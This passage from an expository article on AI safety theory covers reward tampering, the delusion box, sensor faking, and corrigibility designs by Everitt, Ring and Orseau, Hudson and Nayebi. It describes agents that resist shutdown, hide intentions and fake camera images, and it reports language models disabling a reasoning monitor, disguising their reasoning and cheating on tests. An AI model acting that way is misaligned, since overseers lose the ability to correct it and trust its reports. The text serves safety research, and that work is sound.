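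Besides the realistic agent and the hedonistic agent, which rewrites its utility function, the paper describes an "ignorant" agent. This agent scores the future with its current utility function, but assumes that its current policy will choose all its later actions, whatever it does to itself. It therefore assigns exactly the same value to two plans that differ only in a self-modification. Since it has no reason to seek or avoid self-modification, it may modify itself by accident. A robot of this kind could damage its own circuits while reaching for a diamond, because it predicts that it will keep working as before.

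| Agent | Function that scores the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Attitude to self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | future | present or future | seeks it | caring only about survival |
| Ignorant | present | present | indifferent | damaging itself |
| Realistic | present | future | avoids harmful changes | resisting correction |

The realistic agent corresponds to the TI-considering agent in the later paper, and the ignorant agent to the TI-ignoring one. In 2016 Everitt, Filan and colleagues treated the ignorant agent's indifference as a defect, but the later paper presents it as a possible advantage. Both assessments are reasonable, because an indifferent agent has no incentive to prevent either its own mistakes or its designers' corrections.

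### The cost of a stable goal

The theorem about realistic agents measures good behaviour by the initial utility function. If that function is wrong, the theorem guarantees that the agent will reliably pursue the wrong goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent will resist its designers' attempts to change the function. It may also disable parts of its own design that lower expected utility as measured by its current function. For example, designers often make agents try apparently inferior actions to learn about the world, and a realistic agent may modify itself to stop doing this.

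An agent is corrigible if it does not resist correction or shutdown. Keeping the reward function outside the agent does not make it corrigible either. Everitt, Filan and colleagues warn that a hedonistic agent, once it has rewritten its utility function, might care only about surviving to enjoy the result. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a reward maximiser that expects to gain control of its reward has a reason to avoid shutdown even before it tampers, because it could later receive the maximum reward at every step, indefinitely. It also has a reason to hide its intentions until tampering is safe. A realistic agent, too, may oppose a user who wants to switch it off, because it is defending its goal.

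Preserving the current reward function can also do harm when it represents a person whose preferences change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob at first rates this exposure at −100, but once he believes the theories he rates it at +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's rating at that step and plans more than two steps ahead, it accepts the initial loss and converts him. If it scores every step by his initial rating, it leaves him alone when he starts out sceptical. But when he is already a believer at the start, it keeps exposing him to the theories, although he would have returned to his earlier views without its influence. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They compared eight possible objectives and found that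 each either rewarded undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the only optimal course was to do nothing.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward function can make an agent corrigible across all the environments the proof covers, if the agent maximises the discounted sum of its rewards. Under the standard five requirements, a corrigible agent shuts down when asked, does not prevent the request, does not provoke it, builds only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. The environments have a shutdown action that yields zero reward from then on, a tampering action that replaces all later rewards with a very large constant, and catastrophic states that the reward function mistakenly scores above zero.

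An agent that evaluated outcomes with its current reward function would not be drawn to the tampering action, because it would not count the large constant reward that tampering produces. It would still prefer continuing to shutting down in a catastrophic state if its current function scored that state above zero.

Nayebi's remedy gives the agent five separate scores, ranked by importance. Deference to people comes first, followed by keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. The scores' weights differ enough that success at the task cannot make up for disobedience. In a one-round game where an assistant can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off, every optimal policy has it wait.

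In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) instead converts almost any existing goal into one that accepts updates. The formal setting is close to that of Everitt and colleagues. The state of the world includes the agent's goal, and the agent foresees that a new goal would change its later actions. In one example, an agent heading for a target has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. It can refuse the request or make a detour to press a button that prevents such requests.

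Suppose the direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses shutdown and 5 if it accepts, and the detour to press the button is worth 9. The agent will take the direct route and refuse shutdown. If the designers forbid refusal, it will take the detour, because 9 is more than 5. If they reward it for accepting shutdown, it may trigger shutdown requests on purpose to collect the reward.

Hudson's transformation lets the agent refuse shutdown without penalty, but scores each route as if the agent had refused, even if it accepts. It also adds a small bonus for accepting, say 0.1. The direct route is then worth 10 with refusal and 10.1 with acceptance, while the detour is worth at most 9.1. The agent therefore takes the direct route and accepts shutdown if the request comes. It chooses each action only for that action's score, without adding up later rewards, so it gains nothing from preserving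 its goal. The score still accounts for the future, because it predicts how well the original goal would do after a refusal.

Like a TI-ignoring agent, Hudson's transformed agent judges its actions by a future in which its goal does not change. The TI-ignoring agent expects this future because it assumes something false about itself, while Hudson's agent predicts what would happen if it refused the change, which it really could do. Hudson argues that the method can therefore work for an agent that knows it is part of the world, whereas earlier work on interruption had to leave the agent and the shutdown signal out of the state.

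Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible, and that until someone requests an update, the agent performs as well on the original goal as it did before. The proof requires that the original goal assigns no intrinsic value to keeping or changing goals. The performance result also requires that an action has the same effects on the rest of the world whatever goal the agent holds. These conditions resemble the state-based and private assumptions of Everitt and colleagues. Every way of blocking updates other than refusal must also leave the agent at least slightly worse off, because otherwise the agent has no reason to avoid blocking them that way.

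Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had coding tasks they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests, and were told they would be shut down if a monitor found in their written reasoning that they intended to cheat. When their goal was to pass and they knew they could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73% of cases. With the transformed goal they did so in 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated on about 92% of the tasks, compared with 87% under the original goal, because the transformation keeps that goal and removes only the reason to avoid correction. Somebody has to notice the bad goal and send a better one, and Hudson warns that an agent may do serious damage before that happens. Whoever controls the update channel could also use it to redirect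 the agent for their own purposes.

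## Why an agent that scores its observations tampers with its sensors

Current-function evaluation determines which function scores an imagined future, but not what that function takes as input. In Everitt and colleagues' analysis of rocks and diamonds, the reward function's input was the true state of the world. A physical robot's reward function usually has to use sensor readings instead, and the robot's plans can change what those readings will be.

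### Scoring the FAKE plan

As an observation-utility agent, the diamond robot scores each plan by the last camera image it predicts for that plan. Under FAKE, that image shows the ten diamonds in the picture taped over the lens.

| Plan | Diamonds in the box | Predicted image | Reward maximiser's score | Observation-utility agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WORK | 3 | three diamonds | 3 | 3 |
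| REWRITE | 0 | empty box | 100 | 0 |
| FAKE | 0 | ten diamonds | 10 | 10 |

The reward maximiser chooses REWRITE and the observation-utility agent chooses FAKE. The box stays empty either way.

The robot can choose FAKE without being mistaken about anything. It taped up the picture itself and knows that the box is empty, but its utility function depends only on the image, so this knowledge does not affect the score.

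The chance of failure affects the robot's score for FAKE, although it did not affect its score for REWRITE. If FAKE succeeds with probability *q* and otherwise leaves a picture of an empty box, its expected score is 10*q*, which exceeds the 3 from WORK when *q* is above 30%. With a picture of 100 diamonds, the threshold falls to 3%. Better locks on the camera would therefore help only until the robot found a more valuable picture or a better way past the locks.

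According to *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), a reward maximiser can gain by corrupting its observations, its reward function or its reward signal. An agent that uses its current reward function can gain only by corrupting its observations. Everitt and Hutter consider this a significant reduction in the agent's incentives to misbehave. They also show that a future in which every reward signal is at its maximum is optimal for a reward maximiser, even if corruption produced it. For the other agent, such a future is optimal only if the current function also rates it as optimal. That condition rules out REWRITE, but a sufficiently good forgery satisfies it.

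In one hypothetical example, a surveillance system rewarded for a low crime rate short-circuits its cameras so that no crime appears. In another, a factory robot arranges coloured tape in a pattern that its reward function scores as a finished job. A function that penalises something visible, such as crime or dirt, may give a perfect score to a black image, so the agent only has to blind itself. If the function instead rewards something visible, such as diamonds, the agent has to produce a convincing fake, which is harder.

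### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, made the general argument that agents will deceive their own sensors. They divide the world outside the agent into an inner environment, where the real task is, and a delusion box, which stands between the inner environment and the agent. At step *t*, the inner environment produces an observation oₜᵉ, and the agent receives

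oₜ = d(aₜ, oₜᵉ).

The agent's action aₜ has two parts. One is an ordinary action in the inner environment, such as moving an arm. The other is a program for the box, which can turn any observation into any other. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged. For simplicity, the inner environment cannot read the box's program.

The box stands for any way an agent could control its own inputs, such as putting a picture over a lens or altering a camera's software. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a simpler version that acts on a single number, the reward. A delusion function turns the "inner" reward produced by the world into the reward the agent observes. If the agent alters its reward sensor to always report 1, the delusion function returns 1 for every inner reward.

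Ring and Orseau gave the box to four agents modelled on AIXI, the idealised planner that weighs every computable environment. The agents differ only in what they score and which future steps they count. In the table, *m* is a fixed number of steps, and ρ(*h*) is the probability that the agent initially assigned to the history *h*.

| Agent | Utility at a step | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
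| Reward-maximising | the reward contained in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | the next *m* steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations meet the goal, which can happen once; otherwise 0 | all steps, each half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted the latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | the next *m* steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(*h*) | only the step *m* steps ahead |

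### When a reward maximiser uses the box

The reward-maximising agent can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the highest possible value. At first the agent may doubt that the box exists. Let P(box) be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r̄ be the average reward per step it expects without using the box.

If the agent tries to use the box, its average reward is at least P(box) × 1, even if it gets nothing when no box exists. If it doesn't try, its average reward is at most

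P(box) × r̄ + (1 − P(box)) × 1.

The last term assumes that in a world without a box, honest work earns the maximum reward. This is the assumption most favourable to honest work. Even so, the agent prefers the box once

P(box) > 1 − P(box) × (1 − r̄), which rearranges to P(box) > 1/(2 − r̄).

The threshold is two thirds if honest work earns 0.5 on average, one half if it earns nothing, and about 91% if it earns 0.9. An agent that already receives the maximum reward has a threshold of 1, so it has nothing to gain by tampering.

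These figures are upper limits because the calculation strongly favours honest work. If work earned 0.5 whether or not the box existed, the agent would switch at 50% instead of 67%.

The result also depends on the agent learning enough about the box. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored its surroundings and P(box) is high enough for the argument to hold. Hibbard (2014) restates the argument in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* and adds that the agent can bring P(box) as close to 1 as it likes by exploring. If an agent never found or tested the box, its P(box) might stay below the threshold.

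Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" instead of theorems with proofs. Hibbard remarked in 2012 that the arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. He also noted that they do not depend on AIXI's way of weighting environments. They apply to any agent that plans in the same way and assigns probabilities to histories.

### A goal inside the agent

The result is unsurprising for a reward maximiser, since REWRITE had already shown that such an agent will take control of its reward. The goal-seeking agent is the real test of whether putting the reward function inside the agent prevents wireheading. It receives no reward signal. Instead, it applies its own goal function, *g*, to the futures it imagines, as Dewey's design requires, but *g* takes only observations as input.

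For example, suppose *g* returns 1 once three images in a row have shown a full box of diamonds, and that filling the box and recording the images takes ten steps. Because each step counts half as much as the one before, success after ten steps is worth 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. With the delusion box, the robot can produce the three images at once, and success after three steps is worth 2⁻³, or 0.125. The robot multiplies this value by P(box), because the attempt may fail. It prefers the fake images when

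P(box) × 2⁻³ > 2⁻¹⁰, or P(box) > 2⁻⁷.

This is 1 in 128, or just under 0.8%. In general, if the shortest string of observations that meets the goal has length *n* and the real job takes *l* steps, the threshold is 2ⁿ⁻ˡ. The agent therefore has more reason to cheat when the job is long and the evidence of success is short. If the evidence takes as long to fake as the job takes to do, the threshold is 1 and, under this argument, the agent has no reason to use the box.

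The threshold is so low largely because the robot discounts the future steeply. If each step counted 90% as much as the one before, instead of 50%, the same comparison would give a threshold of 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The robot would then need much better evidence that the box exists, but with good enough evidence it would still choose the fake images.

Like a realistic agent, the goal-seeking agent has a reason to preserve *g*. It both protects *g* and feeds it false evidence. These actions don't conflict, because *g* assigns the same value to true and false images.

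In a footnote, Ring and Orseau say that a Gödel machine would not avoid the box either. If its utility function depends on its inputs, the machine may be able to prove that using the box is better.

Whether the goal-seeking agent "wireheads" depends on how broadly the word is defined. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) regards a reward-maximising agent's use of the delusion box as an exact counterpart of a rat sending current into its own brain. An agent without a reward signal has no exact counterpart, but he considers the delusion box the natural way to extend the term to such agents. In this broader sense, an agent with its reward function inside it can still wirehead.

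### Agents that seek predictions or knowledge

The prediction-seeking agent aims only to predict its observations correctly, and has no reward or task to complete. Ring and Orseau argue that it will use the box too, because it can program the box to output something easy to predict, such as an endless series of zeros. Its predictions would then be correct even without an accurate picture of the world.

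They base the argument on how many mistakes the agent must make before it has learned something. Each wrong prediction rules out environments that hold at least half of the remaining weight. If the true environment starts with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the agent may make about 1,000 mistakes before it can predict that environment reliably. The class of all environments that contain a delusion box has more weight than any one of them. If the class had weight 2⁻²⁰, about 20 mistakes would be enough to make the agent confident that some box exists. It would then use the box to block the real observations, because it could make hundreds more mistakes while learning to predict them.

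The knowledge-seeking agent instead prefers histories that it initially considered improbable, because these rule out the most hypotheses about the world. Suppose it could be in any of four equally likely environments, each with a delusion box and each certain to produce a different observation. The agent will look at the inner environment, because that leaves only one possibility, with weight 1/4, and so gives a utility of −1/4. Having the box output zeros would leave all four possibilities and give a utility of −1.

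Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent will not use the box consistently, and that such an agent may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained that an agent can easily fake rewards but cannot put new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows whatever it would put there. He thought that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal that an agent cannot fake in this way.

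The argument does not easily extend to random environments. Hibbard points out that it requires a box that cannot generate random observations. If the box could toss coins, each toss would halve the probability of the agent's history, and the agent would score well while learning nothing about the world. Noise in the inner environment causes the same problem without a box. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments, and that it might otherwise stare forever at the static on an untuned television. He accepted that one could call this self-delusion.

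In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter define a replacement that does not treat noise as information. They show that it learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take, and that it avoids traps it could not escape.

This fixes the knowledge-seeking agent, but it does not help designers who want something other than knowledge. A knowledge-seeking robot would put diamonds in a box only as long as doing so taught it something. Hibbard objects that such agents have very specialised utility functions, and that designers need a way to avoid self-delusion that works for many goals. He proposes scoring the agent's model of the world instead of its observations.

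### Fake diamonds in a grid world

Everitt and colleagues model sensor tampering in their own framework with another version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid world. In this version, the reward function receives only an observation of part of the grid, not the grid's true state. The agent can change that observation by stepping on special tiles that add fake diamonds to it, and another tile clears them.

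Let O₂ be the observation at the second step and Θᴼ₂ the setting that determines how the state appears in it, including any fake diamonds. Two paths lead from the agent's first action, A₁, to its reward at the second step, R₂:

Intended: A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂

Sensor tampering: A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂

On the intended path, the agent moves a diamond, which then appears in the observation. It can also change the view and leave the diamonds where they are. The reward function receives only the observation, O₂, where a real diamond and a fake one can look the same. Everitt and colleagues conclude from this second path that the agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its observations.

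Current-function evaluation doesn't remove this path, because it removes only the arrow from the later reward function to the reward. In this grid world, the agent has an incentive to add fake diamonds if that is easier than moving real ones. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each diamond in view. With one real diamond and three fakes, it would receive 4 at each step, and it would gain nothing by replacing the fakes with real diamonds.

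The approach that protects the reward function does not work for the observation. If the robot scored each plan using an observation it already had, WORK, REWRITE and FAKE would all get the same score, because that observation does not depend on what the robot does next. The robot would instead have to predict what an untouched camera would show after each plan, which requires estimating how many diamonds will really be in the box.

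Everitt and Hutter consider corrupted observations harder to deal with than a corrupted reward function or signal, because the corruption happens earlier in the causal chain, in a part that the agent does not observe. Designers can give the agent a copy of the reward function, but they cannot give it direct access to the state of the world. A reward function that took the agent's actions as input, as well as its observations, would at least have a record that the robot had taped something to the lens.

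### Shared and separate sensors

Tampering with a sensor has a drawback that rewriting a reward function does not, because the agent may need the sensor for other things. LessWrong's encyclopedic entry *delusion box* describes the box as a way for an agent to sabotage its own source of information. The agent learns less about the world from its inputs as it controls more of them.

Suppose the diamond robot scores every image over 100 steps, instead of only the last image. Its one camera shows both the box and the charging station, and its battery lasts 20 steps. Ignoring the time it takes to fetch the diamonds, WORK earns 3 per step, or 300 in total. If the robot covers the lens with its picture, it earns 10 per step but cannot find the charger. It would stop after 20 steps with 200, so it prefers to work.

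Everitt and colleagues note that this restraint depends on the agent and the reward function sharing observations. If the robot has a second camera for finding its way, it can cover the first one for all 100 steps and earn 1,000. Designers might reasonably want to give the reward function its own camera, perhaps bolted to the ceiling where the robot can't easily reach it. This would make tampering harder, but the robot would lose nothing by tampering once it could reach the camera.

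Even a shared camera offers limited protection. The robot could cover the lens for 15 steps, uncover it for 5 to recharge, and repeat this five times, for a total of 750. Or it could cover only the part of the lens that shows the box and leave the charger in view. Similarly, the agent in the grid world can clear the fake diamonds when it needs an accurate view.

Of the agents with a delusion box, the reward maximiser has the easiest task, because its observation consists of a reward and other information, and it can rewrite the reward and leave the rest alone. The tile in *AIXIjs* that gives the agent enormous rewards lets it modify its sensors so that they replace only the reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, which leaves them blind. Ring and Orseau compare using the box to human drug use, and find the comparison closer for these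 two agents than for the reward maximiser, which can still reason and receive information.

Blindness may not matter much to the goal-seeking agent, because it can reach its goal only once. If three false images are enough, it needs to stay safe for only three steps, and it places no value on anything after that.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* proves that sensor tampering is always the best choice under the following assumptions. The reward depends only on observations and lies between 0 and 1. Ordinary task actions affect the observation only by changing the world, and they earn on average at most some amount *c* below 1. A tampering action is available in every state and always earns 1, so the agent loses no reward when it stops observing the world accurately.

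With discount factor γ, an agent that tampers at every step receives a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), as the hedonistic agent did. An agent that starts with a task action receives at most *c* at that step and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards. Tampering at every step is therefore better by at least 1 − *c*, whatever the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and *c* = 0.5, the agent that always tampers receives 10, and the agent that starts with a task action receives at most 9.5.

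The proof doesn't depend on where the reward function is located, so it covers an agent that applies its own fixed function to predicted observations. But it assumes that tampering stays available and keeps yielding reward whatever happens in the world. That assumption is false for the robot with one camera and a battery, because the robot can no longer act after 20 steps with the lens covered.

Ring and Orseau study the danger of tampering more generally by letting the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 when its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise. They then consider a simple case in which a reward maximiser has a delusion box, and its code can either stay the same or turn into a "simpleton" that takes the same action forever and sets the box's output to 0. The reward maximiser can still receive information about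 the inner environment while the box supplies its reward.

This agent has the box supply a reward of 1 while its code is intact, and the reward is 0 once it becomes the simpleton. It therefore has the same utility function as the survival agent, and the same best behaviour. Ring and Orseau expect real reward maximisers with control of their inputs to behave similarly under reasonable circumstances, though their argument covers only the special case. Such an agent would keep watching the world and acting in it, but to protect itself rather than to do its original task.

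The goal-seeking agent cannot use the box and watch for danger at the same time. Ring and Orseau think it will probably either look for a state where it can safely use the box for long enough, or pursue its goal honestly in the inner environment. It might reach a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. It may not pursue its goal honestly if the inner environment is so dangerous that the box is more attractive. The prediction-seeking agent has a similar problem, since the information that would help it survive also makes it likely to mispredict. For both agents, the need for information may delay tampering or lead them to prepare for it carefully.

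An agent might also get around the restraint by building new sensors. It could use them to act in the world while it fed the original sensors invented observations for the reward function to score. Everitt and Hutter reply that their idealised agents choose among policies that use only the original observations and actions, so they would not consider plans that involve new channels. They call this "action-observation grounding" and say that how to ensure it in a practical agent is an open question. Even for an idealised agent the protection is only partial, because the agent can use its original actions to tamper with its original sensors. The robot could also use those actions to build a charger that finds the robot automatically, and then leave the picture over the lens.

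## Scoring the whole history of actions and observations

The diamond robot prefers FAKE because its utility function depends only on the last camera image. Dewey's design allows a broader function, since it scores the complete interaction history, which contains every action as well as every observation. The robot has to send commands to its arm to tape a picture over the lens, and those commands are part of the history. A function that takes them into account could give FAKE a low score even though the last image shows ten diamonds.

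The robot can't get around such a function by deleting its log of past commands. The robot uses the function to score the history it predicts for each plan, and that history would include both the taping and the deletion. Similarly, a delusion box lets an agent choose its observations, but the actions that program the box remain in the history. A design that scored a stored log at the end of the task would not have this protection.

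### Rewarding a single policy

Everitt and colleagues show that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, then some history-based reward function avoids sensor tampering. A deterministic policy always picks the same action for a given history.

The proof builds the reward function from the policy π, which does the task. At each step, the reward is 1 if every action so far is the one π would have chosen, given what the agent had observed by then. After the first departure from π, the reward stays 0. Over *m* steps, an agent that follows π receives a total reward of *m*, and one that first departs from π at step *j* receives at most *j* − 1, so the agent does best by following π. If π doesn't tape anything to the lens, an agent that tapes a picture there gets no further reward, whatever the camera shows afterwards. In the grid world with fake diamonds, such a function rewards the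 agent only for taking one step up, then moving to the right, and then stopping.

The check works because π is deterministic. If π tossed a coin to choose between two actions, no one could tell from a single history whether the agent had tossed the coin or preferred the action it took.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) is the source of the idea, and applies it to badly specified goals of every kind. It defines *H* as the set of histories in which the agent behaves acceptably, and rewards the agent every few steps if its history belongs to *H*. The argument assumes only that *H* is not empty, which is too weak when chance is involved. If a robot can find the diamonds only when a coin lands heads, *H* contains histories in which it finds them, but no policy produces such a history every time. Everitt and colleagues instead assume that some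 policy does the task reliably. They call this a weak assumption but not an entirely trivial one, because in random or unknown environments the observations usually have to reveal something about the task. For example, a robot could not reliably collect diamonds if its camera never showed where they were.

The result has little practical use, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, because the reward function is in effect a written-out copy of the policy π. Designers who could write π would find it easier to install it in the robot directly. They usually turn to a reward function because they don't know π, and they want the function to identify a finished job while the agent searches for a good way to do it. Leike and colleagues mention a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour. A function that rewarded only moves its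 designers had approved would have scored that move at 0.

Listing the acceptable histories is no easier. With only two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, histories of 30 steps, and a camera can produce far more than two images. In practice, a program would have to learn the function from examples. Leike and colleagues point out that the program may be too small to represent the function, may need more data than people can supply, or may generalise wrongly to new histories. Even with the right function, the agent may fail to learn the behaviour the function rewards.

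A history-based function alone also doesn't protect against REWRITE. If the agent replaces the function, the old one no longer determines its reward. Designers can solve this as Dewey does, by having the agent score whole histories with its current function.

### Forbidding known tricks

A more practical function might count the diamonds in the last image but return 0 if the robot has taped anything over the lens. Suppose the robot then thinks of a fourth plan, MIRROR. Under this plan, the robot leaves the box empty and angles a mirror in front of the camera so that the image shows ten diamonds in a locked display case across the room.

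| Plan | Diamonds in the box | Predicted image | Score from the image alone | Score with taping forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WORK | 3 | three diamonds | 3 | 3 |
| FAKE | 0 | ten diamonds | 10 | 0 |
| MIRROR | 0 | ten diamonds | 10 | 10 |

The new rule makes WORK better than FAKE, but the robot chooses MIRROR. If the designers forbade mirrors too, the robot might put a television screen in front of the camera. Each prohibition removes one option, and the robot takes the best of those that remain. Even if the designers forbade 999 of a thousand ways to fake the image, a robot that found the last one would still score 10.

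Broader rules have their own problems. A rule against touching the lens would stop the robot from wiping dust off it, but would still let the robot put a screen a few centimetres in front of it. The designers could forbid every action they had not approved in advance, but then they would be writing out the policy again.

It is also hard to tell from a history whether the robot has taped something over the lens, because the history records actions as motor commands, such as turning the elbow by three degrees or closing the gripper. The same commands might tape up a picture or clean the lens, depending on what the gripper holds. The function would have to infer the commands' effects on the world, partly from images that the robot may have corrupted.

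In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski argues that designers who want a classifier to learn to recognise tampering in general can't work out in advance all the examples it will need. Demski's example is a classifier trained to distinguish successful bridge-building from everything else. An agent that tries to satisfy this classifier has an incentive to play a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. The designers can add counterexamples in which somebody puts a television in front of the camera and the later images look like a real success. But the agent may later discover tricks that neither the designers nor the classifier has encountered, especially if the rest of the system keeps learning while the classifier stays fixed. Demski compares this to punishing a reward maximiser for interfering with its reward circuit, where the designers would also need to know beforehand everything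 they had to punish.

The argument doesn't prove that every classifier will fail, since one trained on screens might also recognise mirrors. But a capable agent picks out histories because they score well, and the designers need the classifier to be right about those histories, which may be unlike anything in the training examples.

Leike and colleagues report an experiment with Atari games in which a fixed evaluator failed in this way. Researchers trained a reward model, a program that learns to score behaviour from human feedback, then froze it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score fell sharply. The agent was exploiting errors in the model without tampering with a sensor. Tampering could make such errors easier to exploit, because an agent normally has to cause events in its environment to get a misleading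 series of observations, whereas an agent with a delusion box can produce the observations directly.

Leike and colleagues suggest reducing the problem by having people keep giving feedback while the agent trains, so that the reward model can learn about loopholes as the agent finds them. This gives up the fixed classifier that Demski criticises. But people can correct only the tricks they notice, usually after the agent has used them, and an agent that plans like the TI-considering agent may try to prevent the correction.

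### AIXI with a utility function over histories

In *Universal agents and utility functions* (2012), a post on LessWrong, Anja Heinisch replaced the sum of rewards that AIXI maximises with the utility of the whole sequence of actions and observations:

U(a₁o₁ a₂o₂ … aₘoₘ)

Here aᵢ and oᵢ are the action and observation at step *i*. The rest of AIXI stays the same. Heinisch wanted to avoid cases in which, for example, a person called Bob rewards AIXI by pressing a button, because a sufficiently intelligent AIXI could threaten or deceive Bob, or have somebody else take his place.

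Heinisch called the new approach strictly safer than using rewards, but also strictly harder, because designers have to know the utility function in advance. Whether it is safer depends on which function they choose, since they could choose the sum of rewards, which is itself a function of the history.

A commenter objected that the machine can judge outcomes only by its sensors, so the designers would still need a way for it to distinguish good outcomes from those that only look good. Alex Mennen made a similar objection in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012), that the function still receives only what the agent can see, not what is happening outside it. Mennen granted that a function that also receives the agent's actions could penalise attempts at wireheading. But the agent would exploit any flaw in the penalty, so the penalty would have to be perfect, and Heinisch's formula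 gives little guidance on how to write one.

Mennen proposed scoring the possible worlds behind the observations instead. Mennen's utility function takes as input the agent's actions and *q*, one of the environment programs that AIXI considers. Together, these determine everything that happens. Two programs can produce the same camera images from different events, and the function can give them different scores.

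In a follow-up post, *Save the princess* (2013), Heinisch proved that a function over histories can express the same preferences. If U(*q*, *h*) is the utility of history *h* when program *q* is running the world, then the designers can define

U(*h*) = Σ_q P(*q* | *h*) · U(*q*, *h*),

where P(*q* | *h*) is the probability of the program given the history. Hay's utility function over effects in the world converts into Dewey's in the same way.

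Suppose the diamond robot finds an unlabelled switch and predicts that the camera will show ten diamonds after it presses the switch. In some of the programs it considers, the switch drops ten real diamonds into the box, and in the others it sends a false picture to the camera. If the programs with real diamonds have total probability *p*, and the function assigns zero to false pictures, pressing the switch is worth 10*p*. With *p* = 0.2 it is worth 2, so the robot prefers WORK, which is worth 3. A function that only counted diamonds in the image would score the switch at 10.

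The 2012 objection therefore doesn't show that a function over histories must reward sensor tampering. If the history contains evidence that an image is false, the right function can use it. But that function is difficult to write, because scoring the switch correctly requires a method for inferring what is in the box from everything the robot has done and seen. Heinisch also noted that the conversion divides by a quantity that no program can compute exactly. The resulting function can be harder to approximate than the functions it came from, so Heinisch tentatively preferred Mennen's form.

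*Save the princess* also argues that an agent with a "well-specified" utility function will not choose to build a delusion box. The proof assumes that the designers have identified every program in which a certain action builds the box and set the action's utility to 0 in each. The agent then takes the action only if it is beneficial enough in the remaining programs, as the switch is when *p* exceeds 30%. This assumption leaves out most of the problem, because designers who overlooked the possibility that the switch sends a false picture might have scored it 10 in those programs too. Heinisch's title refers to such an oversight, in which the designers want the agent to rescue a damsel in distress and it rescues a princess in Super Mario.

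### When an optimal policy exists

Utility functions over histories raise a separate mathematical problem when the agent's life has no fixed end, because there may be no best policy. Mennen gave an example in 2012 in which an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step *n* is worth 1 − 1/*n*. Pressing at step 10 is worth 0.9 and pressing at step 100 is worth 0.99. Whichever step the agent picks, it would do better to wait one step longer, but if it waits forever it gets 0.

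Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use nearly the same example. They prove that an optimal policy for AIXI does exist if the utility function is continuous. Continuity means that the first *n* steps of a history determine its utility more and more closely as *n* grows, so events in the distant future can change it only slightly. The utility function in the button example is not continuous, because a history in which the agent has waited a million steps may still end up worth almost 1 or exactly 0.

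The proof combines continuity with compactness, a property of the set of histories. Any sequence of better and better policies contains a subsequence that agrees with some limiting policy for longer and longer stretches of time. Continuity then ensures that the limiting policy's value equals the value the sequence approaches. In the button example, the limiting policy is to wait forever, and its value falls to 0 because the utility function is not continuous.

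Wyeth and Hutter also had to decide how to score histories that break off. Some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing observations, which researchers often interpret as the agent's death. On that reading, the designers must also assign utilities to finite histories. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that one could instead treat the missing predictions as ignorance about what comes next. They study a rule under which the agent assumes the worst possible continuation, and show that this rule gives the same values as the usual formula when the possible rewards are non-negative and include 0.

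They mention AI alignment as one reason to study such agents, since AIXI's pursuit of reward might lead it to seek power in ways that harm its creators' interests, but they do not analyse tampering. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the paper, Wyeth writes that the paper does not directly address how to write a utility function that is both safe and useful, and doubts that writing one is easy.

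The existence theorem also applies to utility functions that encourage tampering. For example, the number of diamonds in the camera image at step 100 is a continuous function of the history, because nothing after step 100 can affect it. The theorem therefore guarantees that a robot with this utility function has an optimal policy, which is to choose FAKE if its only choices are WORK, REWRITE and FAKE.

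The continuity theorem may not cover a rule against tampering. Suppose a robot that runs forever gets a utility of 1 if it never tampers with its camera and 0 if it ever does. This function is not continuous, because one act of tampering would reduce the utility from 1 to 0 however long the robot had behaved well. An optimal policy still exists if the robot can leave the camera alone forever, but the theorem does not prove this.

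## Scoring the agent's model of the world

A capable agent has to predict the results of its actions, so it already makes the kind of inference needed to score the unlabelled switch. Hibbard's model-based utility function uses these inferences for scoring as well as prediction. The agent infers a model of the world from its history, and its utility function scores the world as modelled instead of the observations.

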